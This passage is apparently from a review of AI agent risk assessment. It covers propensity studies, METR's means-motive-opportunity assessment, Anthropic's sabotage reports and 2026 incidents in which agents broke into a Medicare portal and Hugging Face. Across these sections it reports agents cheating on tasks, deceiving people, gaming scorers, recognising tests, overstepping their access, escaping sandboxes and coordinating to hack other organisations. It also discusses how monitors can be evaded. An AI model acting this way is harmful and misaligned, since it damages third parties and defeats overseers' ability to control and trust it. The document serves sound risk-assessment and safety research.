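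The company still has to enforce each constraint with specific controls. Analysts can check only the connections they have drawn. In the password example, the agent could get restricted data through another agent with wider permissions. The STPA diagram that Carlucci and colleagues drew has no arrow for this route because it contains a single agent, even though their description of the company mentions agents that share code and findings. They kept the diagram simple to make the analysis manageable. Barrett and colleagues also left interactions between agents out of their study. A bigger diagram could include the missing arrow, but only if someone thought of that route.

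The diagram also leaves out the inside of the agent. Carlucci and colleagues report that they could use STPA almost unchanged, whereas *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts must reinterpret STPA's steps for control systems that learn by trial and error. Carlucci and colleagues probably needed few changes because they treat the agent as a single box that sends and receives commands, so they did not have to analyse how it decides.

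This shows in their 35 types of loss scenario, one of which is that the agent finds another way when a restriction blocks it. That describes goal-directed behaviour fairly, but the company can't learn from it which way the agent will find. The table also lists writing code with a backdoor or other vulnerability as an unsafe action, and links it only to over-trust, in which a controller becomes too confident to keep checking. It has no explanation in which the agent wants the backdoor. Mylius does consider an agent that deliberately deceives people, because the threat model had already supplied that agent's aim.

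A more basic limitation is that FRAM, as Carlucci and colleagues explain, assumes people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that strategically adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption. None of their four patterns requires such an agent, but the patterns are still relevant if the agent is strategic, because safeguards weakened through ordinary use will also be weaker against deliberate attempts to defeat them.

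But an estimate that is based on ordinary variation could then be far too low. In the example with four safeguards, the figure of one problem in 10,000 is correct for problems that arise by chance. An agent that knew which problems all four safeguards miss could cause one of those every time.

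## Measuring what models tend to do: a propensity study from the UK AI Security Institute

How often an agent would try to get past its safeguards depends on its propensities. Researchers can estimate these by giving the agent many opportunities to misbehave and counting how often it takes them, without knowing how it makes decisions. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published the study in April 2026.

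### The criticism behind the study

In earlier experiments, models had blackmailed a fictional employee and resisted being shut down. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who also worked at the Institute, argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that many such experiments could not support strong claims about what models tend to do. They compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

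The ape researchers relied on impressive anecdotes. For example, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted all the signs made by another chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues found a similar problem in a well-known story about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to the worker to get past a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

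They also objected to the lack of control conditions. In some experiments, researchers told a model both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down, then reported that it sometimes avoided shutdown. A model might respond just as inconsistently to a harmless conflict, such as having to recommend one dessert after learning that another was better. Unless researchers also test a harmless version, they can't tell whether they have found self-preservation or a reaction to contradictory instructions.

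A single case may show that a hazard exists, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases. But a risk assessor also needs to know how often the behaviour occurs and under what conditions.

### Eleven environments and twelve factors

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 environments, each giving a model the opportunity for one specific kind of "unsanctioned behaviour". In one, the model picks out important messages for a chief executive and could suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters email and could mark a report of an AI security incident as spam. The researchers avoided the word "misaligned" because it would imply that they knew the cause of the behaviour.

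They then varied 12 factors. Six are strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system that is planning to achieve something:

| Strategic factor | What the researchers varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the model's instructions give it a goal, such as business results | Among the largest increases |
| Goal conflict | Whether the company's plans clash with the model's goal | Among the largest increases |
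| Threat | Whether the company plans to replace or restrict an AI | Less consistent |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read the model's reasoning | Less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether a person will check the model's actions | Weak and inconsistent |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything | Small |

The six non-strategic factors include the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently. Both kinds of instruction also had large effects.

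A computer set the factors for each run at random and independently of one another. The researchers collected 628,653 runs and used a language model to judge whether each contained the behaviour being studied. They had published their questions and planned analysis beforehand, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gives favourable results. They later made small changes, such as dropping three expensive models.

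To separate the effects of the factors, they used logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned behaviour) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

Here b is the starting point for a particular model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor at its current setting. The regression measures effects as changes in the odds. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 50% to about 67%. The researchers used a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

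The first versions of the environments typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers had to rewrite them until some models misbehaved. This can produce false results. Suppose researchers rewrite a scenario in which a company threatens to replace a model until the model misbehaves. Removing the threat will then probably reduce the misbehaviour even if the threat had no effect, because they tuned everything else with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each rewrite on randomly chosen models and settings.

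### How strategic the behaviour was

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each group improved the regression's predictions. Suppose that the strategic factors alone improve the score by 60 points, the non-strategic ones alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 points if they enter the regression first and 50 if they enter it after the others. The average is 55 of the 100 points, so their share is 55%. In the real data their share was slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. It did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable.

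The figure is a share of what the regression could explain, so it does not mean that half of the misbehaviour was strategic. When the researchers checked a few combinations of model and environment, even a regression with extra factors captured on average only about half of what the settings could have explained. They also describe the division into strategic and non-strategic factors as a judgement call.

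Some of the results are evidence against far-sighted planning. A system that misbehaves to achieve something should do so more often when the act is likely to work, but efficacy had little effect. Efficacy should also matter more when the system has a goal, but an exploratory test found no significant evidence of this. The researchers caution that the models may not have noticed the efficacy cues, which were subtler than the threats and conflicts, often described over several paragraphs.

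The raw counts also give little sign of a special concern for survival. In 6% of runs across all models, the model suppressed the message recommending that the company discontinue the AI. In two similar environments, where the message recommended cancelling the AI's planned improvements or its wider rollout, the figure was 5%. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not run every model equally often in each environment.

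The clearest trend was that more capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of it came from one environment. In that environment, a manager asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of runs, often because it asked the manager for confirmation first, which could be sensible caution. When the researchers excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, and strategic factors explained less of what they did.

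### What a risk assessor can use

A study like this measures how often a model behaves in a certain way under stated conditions. An assessor can use that rate without knowing what causes the behaviour, much as an engineer can use the failure rate of a type of valve without knowing why each one failed.

But the rates don't carry over well to ordinary use. The overall figure, 21% of runs, comes from environments tuned to produce misbehaviour, and the researchers oversampled the riskier settings. They emphasise relative effects instead, mainly because changes in a rate help to distinguish between explanations of the behaviour. An assessor could also use these effects to adjust a known rate. If a company has measured a rate of 1% in its own system, and learns that a conflict between the agent's instructions and its new strategy would double the odds, it can expect about 2%. This assumes that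 the effect is the same in its system as in the tests.

In 978 runs, GPT-5.2 never suppressed the message about discontinuing the AI, but by the usual statistical rule its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that faced the same situation 10,000 times a year would suppress about 30 messages.

The method also depends on the researchers' list of behaviours to count, though it doesn't require them to know how a model would decide. A model that delivered the message and then undermined the recommendation in a way the list didn't cover would have passed.

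### What behaviour leaves open about new conditions

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can prove about an agent's choices in conditions the observer has never seen. It begins with a case unusually favourable to the observer. The agent always does what it believes is best and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment. The observer knows the agent's goal and has data on the results of every action.

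In the main example, an AI system recommends one of two treatments, here called A and B. In the records, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B for half. Among the other patients, each treatment works for a third. The system therefore recommends A, which works for 60% of patients overall, compared with 40% for B.

Now the hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The records don't show how well the treatments work for people whose blood pressure is good only because of the drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit the records equally well. Under the first, A would work for 80% of these patients and B for 20%, while under the second, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. A system with the first set of beliefs would keep recommending A and one with the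 second would switch to B, so nobody could tell from the records which treatment the hospital's system would recommend.

For a simple case like this, their main theorem reduces to a short inequality. Let q be the share of recorded cases in which the new condition already held, and let s_A and s_B be the success rates of the two actions in those cases. The observer can rule out B only if

q × s_A > q × s_B + (1 − q)

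The left side is the lowest success rate A could have under the new condition, assuming it fails in all the other cases. The right side is the highest success rate B could have, assuming it succeeds in all of them. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out that the system would choose B. If 70% of the recorded patients had had good blood pressure, the two sides would have been 0.7 and 0.65, and the observer could have ruled that out. Bellot and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from behaviour alone.

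Two further results are more worrying for safety testing. If the agent learns that conditions have changed, but the observer doesn't know how they changed, the observer can't rule out any action. The same is true if the agent pursues a hidden goal and the observer can't assume anything about its relation to the intended one. If the two goals are closely correlated, the observer can again derive bounds, though looser ones.

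These are limits on what an observer can prove, and most useful forecasts fall short of proof. Bellot and colleagues also show that observing an agent in more environments tightens the bounds, which is a good reason to vary conditions as Järviniemi and colleagues did. But moving from a test to real use can change many things at once, and assessors may not know what they are, which is close to the case in which they can't rule anything out.

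### Whether the goal is in the observer's head

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse running towards some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese or anything that stops its hunger. All these descriptions fit its behaviour, so an observer has to choose one before measuring anything. If one of two mice walks away from the cheese, the second can't tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well the observer's model fits the system, not an underlying property of it.

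They doubt that looking inside the system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and a program that examined the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against the audits described earlier, which examined a network's activity while it was running and found traces of planted objectives.

This is only a weak objection to the basic counts in *Propensity Inference*, because they don't depend on attributing a goal to the model. Two people who disagree about why a model suppressed a message can still agree that it did. Where two goals would explain the same behaviour, researchers can also change the situation so that each goal would lead to different behaviour. For example, they can remove the threat to the model and leave everything else in place.

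The objection applies more strongly to how those counts are interpreted. Someone had to decide that asking a manager for confirmation was unsanctioned, and that a goal conflict is strategic while an instruction to act independently is not. The results changed noticeably when Järviniemi and colleagues left out the ambiguous environments. They acknowledge that they did not explicitly model the systems' beliefs or goals, and that their data therefore provide no direct evidence about scheming. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They recommend observing agents in realistic simulations, which is roughly what the study did.

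### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, because such suspicion would make the results a poorer guide to real use. Claude Opus 4.5 showed suspicion in 30% of the transcripts they scanned, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, did so in only one of 1,580. Anthropic's newest models had the highest rates. The researchers could not see the full reasoning of many of the other companies' models, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

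Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. Testers will measure a rate of 7% if it suspects a test 30% of the time, but only 0.9% if it suspects one 91% of the time, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in one environment. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how suspicion affected behaviour, but their data did not provide strong evidence either way. Goal conflict also made the Claude 4.5 models more suspicious, so the study may have underestimated how much goal conflict affects their behaviour.

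In their review of the evidence for loss of control, Uuk and colleagues considered a broader property, situational awareness, which is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. They rated it "weakly implausible", the only one of eight properties for which the evidence pointed against the risk. Stricter scoring would change the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring would change it to "weakly plausible". Their main doubt about the positive findings was that models may recognise published tests from their training data.

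The review covers studies found by August 2025 and mostly concerns capabilities, so it does not assess *Propensity Inference*. The newer results cast doubt on whether the negative rating applies to later models, at least for the ability to recognise tests. But memorisation could explain some of these results. Opus 4.5 was suspicious in 69% of transcripts from one environment adapted from a published experiment on blackmail, but in only about 15% from two others adapted from the same experiment.

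By the review's standards, the controls in *Propensity Inference* probably make it better at measuring what it set out to measure than at predicting behaviour in real use. The paper makes the same distinction. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators rely more on tests of deceptive behaviour than on models' self-reports, and that they support more realistic tests and monitoring after release. They add that monitoring can't be enough for the most severe cases, because people might not detect the loss of control or be able to recover from it.

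## METR's assessment of means, motive and opportunity at four AI companies

Studying agents where people already depend on them can show what they do in real use. AI companies usually use their newest agents before anyone else can, and give them wide access. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

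METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means (the ability to take the harmful actions), the motive (a tendency to attempt them) and the opportunity (safeguards weak enough for an attempt to succeed), without first listing the steps they would take. An agent needs all three whichever route it takes, so an assessor who can show that one is missing doesn't have to know the routes. The argument from inability in probabilistic risk assessment works in the same way, but covers only the means.

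### Access and editorial control

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers). The companies also described how their staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies could not veto. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

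METR discloses the concessions it made to get this access. A company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have announced it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell from the report which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards.

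### Means

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of how they use agents, and eight open-ended challenges as evidence of means. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR also considered things that nobody had seen agents do.

Agents did best on work where they could easily check their progress, completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions, all of which a lasting rogue deployment would need.

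80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary from a careers non-profit, quotes an example from the full report. A METR researcher collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting round Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart, and inventing a good strategy is presumably harder than recognising one.

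### Motive

METR collected incidents from the companies' private reports, the documents they publish with new models, and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how much it did to avoid detection. METR also considered what the companies' training rewarded. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks and artificial demonstrations of misalignment, the kind of evidence that Summerfield and colleagues had criticised.

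Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks, or to appear to have finished them. On one programming task that METR had made very hard, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, according to 80,000 Hours. In another case, the same model was told to solve a problem with GPT-3.5, but its account had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, then searched the internet for a free AI model and used that instead.

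80,000 Hours explains how such habits could lead to a rogue deployment. Agents usually work with limited computing power, and taking more could benefit an agent that has learned to complete its task almost regardless of the consequences.

METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that wants extra computing power only to finish a task has little reason to keep a rogue deployment running afterwards, or to defend it against an investigation.

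### Opportunity

METR concluded from information about the models' architecture that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A monitor that reads the written reasoning therefore has a good chance of noticing a complicated plan. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and it could be disabled or fooled.

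METR based its assessment partly on an exercise in which one of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model. Rein got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but was able to plan in private. A model has to plan where the monitors can read it, and METR judged that they would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read Rein's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

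A single harmful action had a fair chance of going unnoticed, but a rogue agent would need many actions to achieve much. Rein estimated that the company would catch such an agent within days, or at most weeks. If monitors caught one suspicious action in ten (an invented figure), an agent that took one such action would probably escape detection, but one that took 30 would have only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). This assumes that each action carries the same risk of detection, independent of the others. An agent that found a type of action the monitors always miss could repeat it indefinitely.

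### What METR concluded

METR concluded that agents at the time "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

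METR did not assign a probability to any of these findings. 80,000 Hours restated the conclusion more strongly, saying that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to pursue "their own independent goals". The evidence on motive supports the weaker claim that agents will break rules to achieve the goals people give them.

The assessment's scope was also limited. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes its subject as agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company. That excludes misuse by people, accidents, and harm agents cause to the companies' customers.

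### Anthropic's own argument

Anthropic had already assessed itself in a similar way. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions on its own that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It judged this "sabotage risk" very low, but not completely negligible. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* reached the same conclusion for the more capable Opus 4.6.

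The 2026 argument depends on four claims:

1. Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. Anthropic's tests, monitoring and interpretability research found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
4. It is also limited in its ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would find ambitious sabotage very difficult with the safeguards in place.

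The first three claims concern motive. The fourth connects means with opportunity, because safeguards too weak to stop a skilled saboteur may still stop a clumsy one.

Anthropic then applied the claims to eight pathways, including a persistent rogue deployment inside the company, poisoning the training data of future models and distorting decisions within governments. For each pathway, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be. The first three claims make it unlikely that the model has the consistent goal that frequent misbehaviour requires, and according to the fourth, it lacks the skills that difficult actions require. Anthropic also expected to restrict or modify the model if it clearly detected a handful of attempts.

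Anthropic's argument combines the two kinds of analysis. It still lists pathways, but much of the reassurance comes from claims about the model that would also apply to unlisted pathways. The argument is weakest for a pathway that needs only a few easy actions. Anthropic accepts that such a pathway would need its own safeguards, but nobody can design those for a pathway they haven't thought of.

### What the reviewers disputed

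METR reviewed both reports and agreed with their overall conclusions. In the first, Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would have to plan its deception in writing. METR's main objection, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was that simple deception might not need any planning, so Opus 4 might have learned to conceal a bad goal without it.

The review also uncovered a mistake in Anthropic's statement to METR that training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

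METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more critical. METR rated itself "uncertain" about the third claim, that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from the assessment. It expected the model to recognise many of the tests as artificial, and it knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

This doubt affected three of the eight pathways: deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoned training data and distorted government decisions. METR found significant problems with Anthropic's reasoning about all three because it relied heavily on the assessment. These were also the only pathways for which Anthropic had rated the model's lack of harmful tendencies as a strong protection. Anthropic had rated this protection as moderate for the other five, and METR agreed with its conclusions about them.

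METR's other major objection concerned means. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities was a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that they might have felt pressure to do so.

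METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is useful evidence about common or careless misbehaviour. It is less useful for ruling out a model that waits for a rare opportunity, and it comes too late to inform the decision to release. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, although METR only had to reword one minor point.

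Anthropic's later assessments became less reassuring. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had previously argued that a new model was probably safe because earlier, similar models had behaved well. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic now gave that argument less weight because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

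### Turning the three questions into a score

METR and Anthropic both combined their evidence by judgement. Huang and colleagues instead turned similar evidence into a single score for each model. They borrowed from criminology and psychology the idea that harmful conduct requires motivation, capability and weak control together, and divided the three factors into 13 aspects:

| Factor | Aspects |
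|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging (hiding abilities), deception, persuasion, sabotage of controls |

They measured the aspects with 29 sets of tasks and multiplied the three factor scores together. Multiplying treats all three factors as necessary, so a model with no misaligned motive would score zero however capable it was.

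The 13 models comprised ten from Chinese companies, half of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen, along with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider too low to suggest that loss of control is close. Capability alone did not determine the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure because it did more to evade monitoring. Most models were good at recognising that they were being monitored, with an average score of 0.71 for situational awareness, but they were much less inclined to respond with sandbagging (0.18) or sabotage (0.21).

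To test whether the scores predicted failures, the researchers ran each model through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a second model, GPT-4.1, did not detect this. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, so the scores account for about 70% of the variation between models. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the scores account for about a third of the variation. The scores are therefore better at ranking models than at predicting which situations will go wrong.

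The scenarios also supplied some of the motive. In one, the agent's instructions tell it to keep a hidden copy of malware that a user has asked it to delete. A model that keeps the copy may simply be obeying bad instructions, so the failure rate partly measures obedience.

The breakdown into aspects helped the researchers choose safeguards. One Qwen model failed in 32% of cases. Training it against the motives on which it had scored worst reduced this to 25%, and also telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced it to 22%. Training against all five motives reduced failures as much as the targeted training but damaged the model's general abilities more.

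### Which routes the assessor still has to know

An assessor can judge means and motive without a complete list of routes. In the password example, an assessor who knew that the agent breaks rules to finish its tasks would expect it to keep trying after the company deletes the saved passwords. But to judge whether it will succeed, the assessor has to know that another agent with wider permissions can fetch the data. Judging opportunity therefore still requires listing some of the routes. METR's researcher had to search for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and could have missed some.

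The assessor also has to decide which harm to assess. METR's conclusion is about rogue deployments. An agent that quietly poisoned training data while doing its assigned job would not need a rogue deployment, and might not need the stealth or planning that METR found lacking.

### How far the comparison with crime goes

Detectives use means, motive and opportunity to narrow down suspects after a known crime, whereas AI assessors use them before any crime has occurred. The model being assessed may be running as thousands of separate copies. These can behave differently because they have different instructions or have read different documents, so there may be no single motive to find. Anthropic allows for this by distinguishing goals that a model pursues everywhere from misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. It admits that its case against the second is weaker, because no set of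 tests can cover every context.

Harm may also occur without a motive in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's definition of the threat includes innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. METR focuses on intentional harm and so leaves these out, although its measure of overreach would count an agent that deleted a company's backups to make room for its own files.

A more serious difficulty is that the three factors aren't independent. Suppose a model has invented scores of 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion, which multiply to 0.12. Its successor has the same motive and capability but scores 0.8 for evasion, so its true score is 0.19. If the successor also uses this skill to hide its motive during testing, and testers measure the motive as 0.1, they will calculate a score of only 0.05 and rate the more dangerous model as safer.

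METR's conclusion from early 2026 is fairly well protected against this error because it rested mainly on agents lacking the means to sustain a large rogue deployment. That would hold even if the agents had been hiding their motives, provided they weren't also hiding their abilities. As agents become more capable, this argument will weaken, and assessors will have to rely more on evidence about motive just as models become better at concealing their motives.

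A model's written reasoning is some of the best evidence assessors have about its motives, and monitors rely on it to catch misbehavior. If a company built a model that could reason at length without writing anything down, assessors would lose much of that evidence and monitors would miss much more. METR knew that this had not yet happened because the companies had told it how their models worked. Participation was voluntary, so a company that had built such a model could have declined to take part or withdrawn without any public announcement.

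## The agent incidents of 2026 as a test of earlier risk assessments

In the months after METR's assessment, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had acted on other organisations' computer systems without permission. Assessors had already published their expectations, which can therefore be compared with what happened.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public health spending in Australia. Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails the government released to parliament. The agent was running without the usual safeguards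 of OpenAI's public models.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's public account did not support the prime minister's claim that the agent had written files to a server. However, the released emails show that OpenAI had told the agency about one such file two weeks earlier.

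OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, and did so by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the company also set up a local task force on AI cyber risk.

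### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July incident was much more serious. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned a shared internal service into a message board, reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, and searched other companies' systems for solutions. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

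About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and credentials, and copied private test data into a public dataset. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

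Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. It had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know how significant this was.

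OpenAI withdrew the model mainly responsible, paused some training and isolated its test environments more strictly. When its more capable models are tested with tools, it now requires monitoring of their written reasoning. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

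### Anthropic's smaller cases

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that its Claude models had taken on real systems. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), the assigned tasks included web research, scientific analysis and filling in forms.

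Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, so it notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four other cases, which Anthropic considered much more severe than these. In those four, a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and it attacked real organisations while trying to complete the exercises.

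### What assessors had foreseen

Assessors had already described the general behaviour. METR had found in the spring that agents routinely overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, and The Decoder notes that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covered tests for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by unintended means. According to the summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model got round restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs. A rate just below that would still produce almost 100 cases a day at a company whose agents generated a million outputs a day.

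Earlier risk assessments paid less attention to how this behaviour could lead to serious harm. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report explicitly excluded "test-hardcoding", a form of cheating in which a model writes the expected answers into its program. This was a reasonable way to keep the report manageable, but a year later, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a test.

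The systems-safety study by Carlucci and colleagues, published a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, came closer to anticipating it. Its hazard H-4, a mismatch between safeguards and the model's abilities, describes OpenAI's tests well. Its loss scenarios also included late warnings and an agent that gets around a restriction. But the study left out messages between agents, which were central to the intrusion.

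OpenAI had blocked direct access to the internet and tested the barrier, so it must have considered that a model might try to get through. However, it had not found the flaws that the agents used. No assessor could be expected to list the breached Medicare portal as a target, but METR's finding already implied that an agent denied data by one source might try to get it improperly from another.

### How well the evidence supports the stated causes

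In the Medicare case, the agent moved to a second agency after failing at the first, which suggests persistence. It may instead have misread its permissions. Novaknown points out that the portal was a public service from which anyone could download statistics anonymously, so the agent may not have recognised where public access ended. Its written reasoning might show which explanation is right.

There is far more evidence about the Hugging Face incident. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. But in August it reported that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group, while others refused to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

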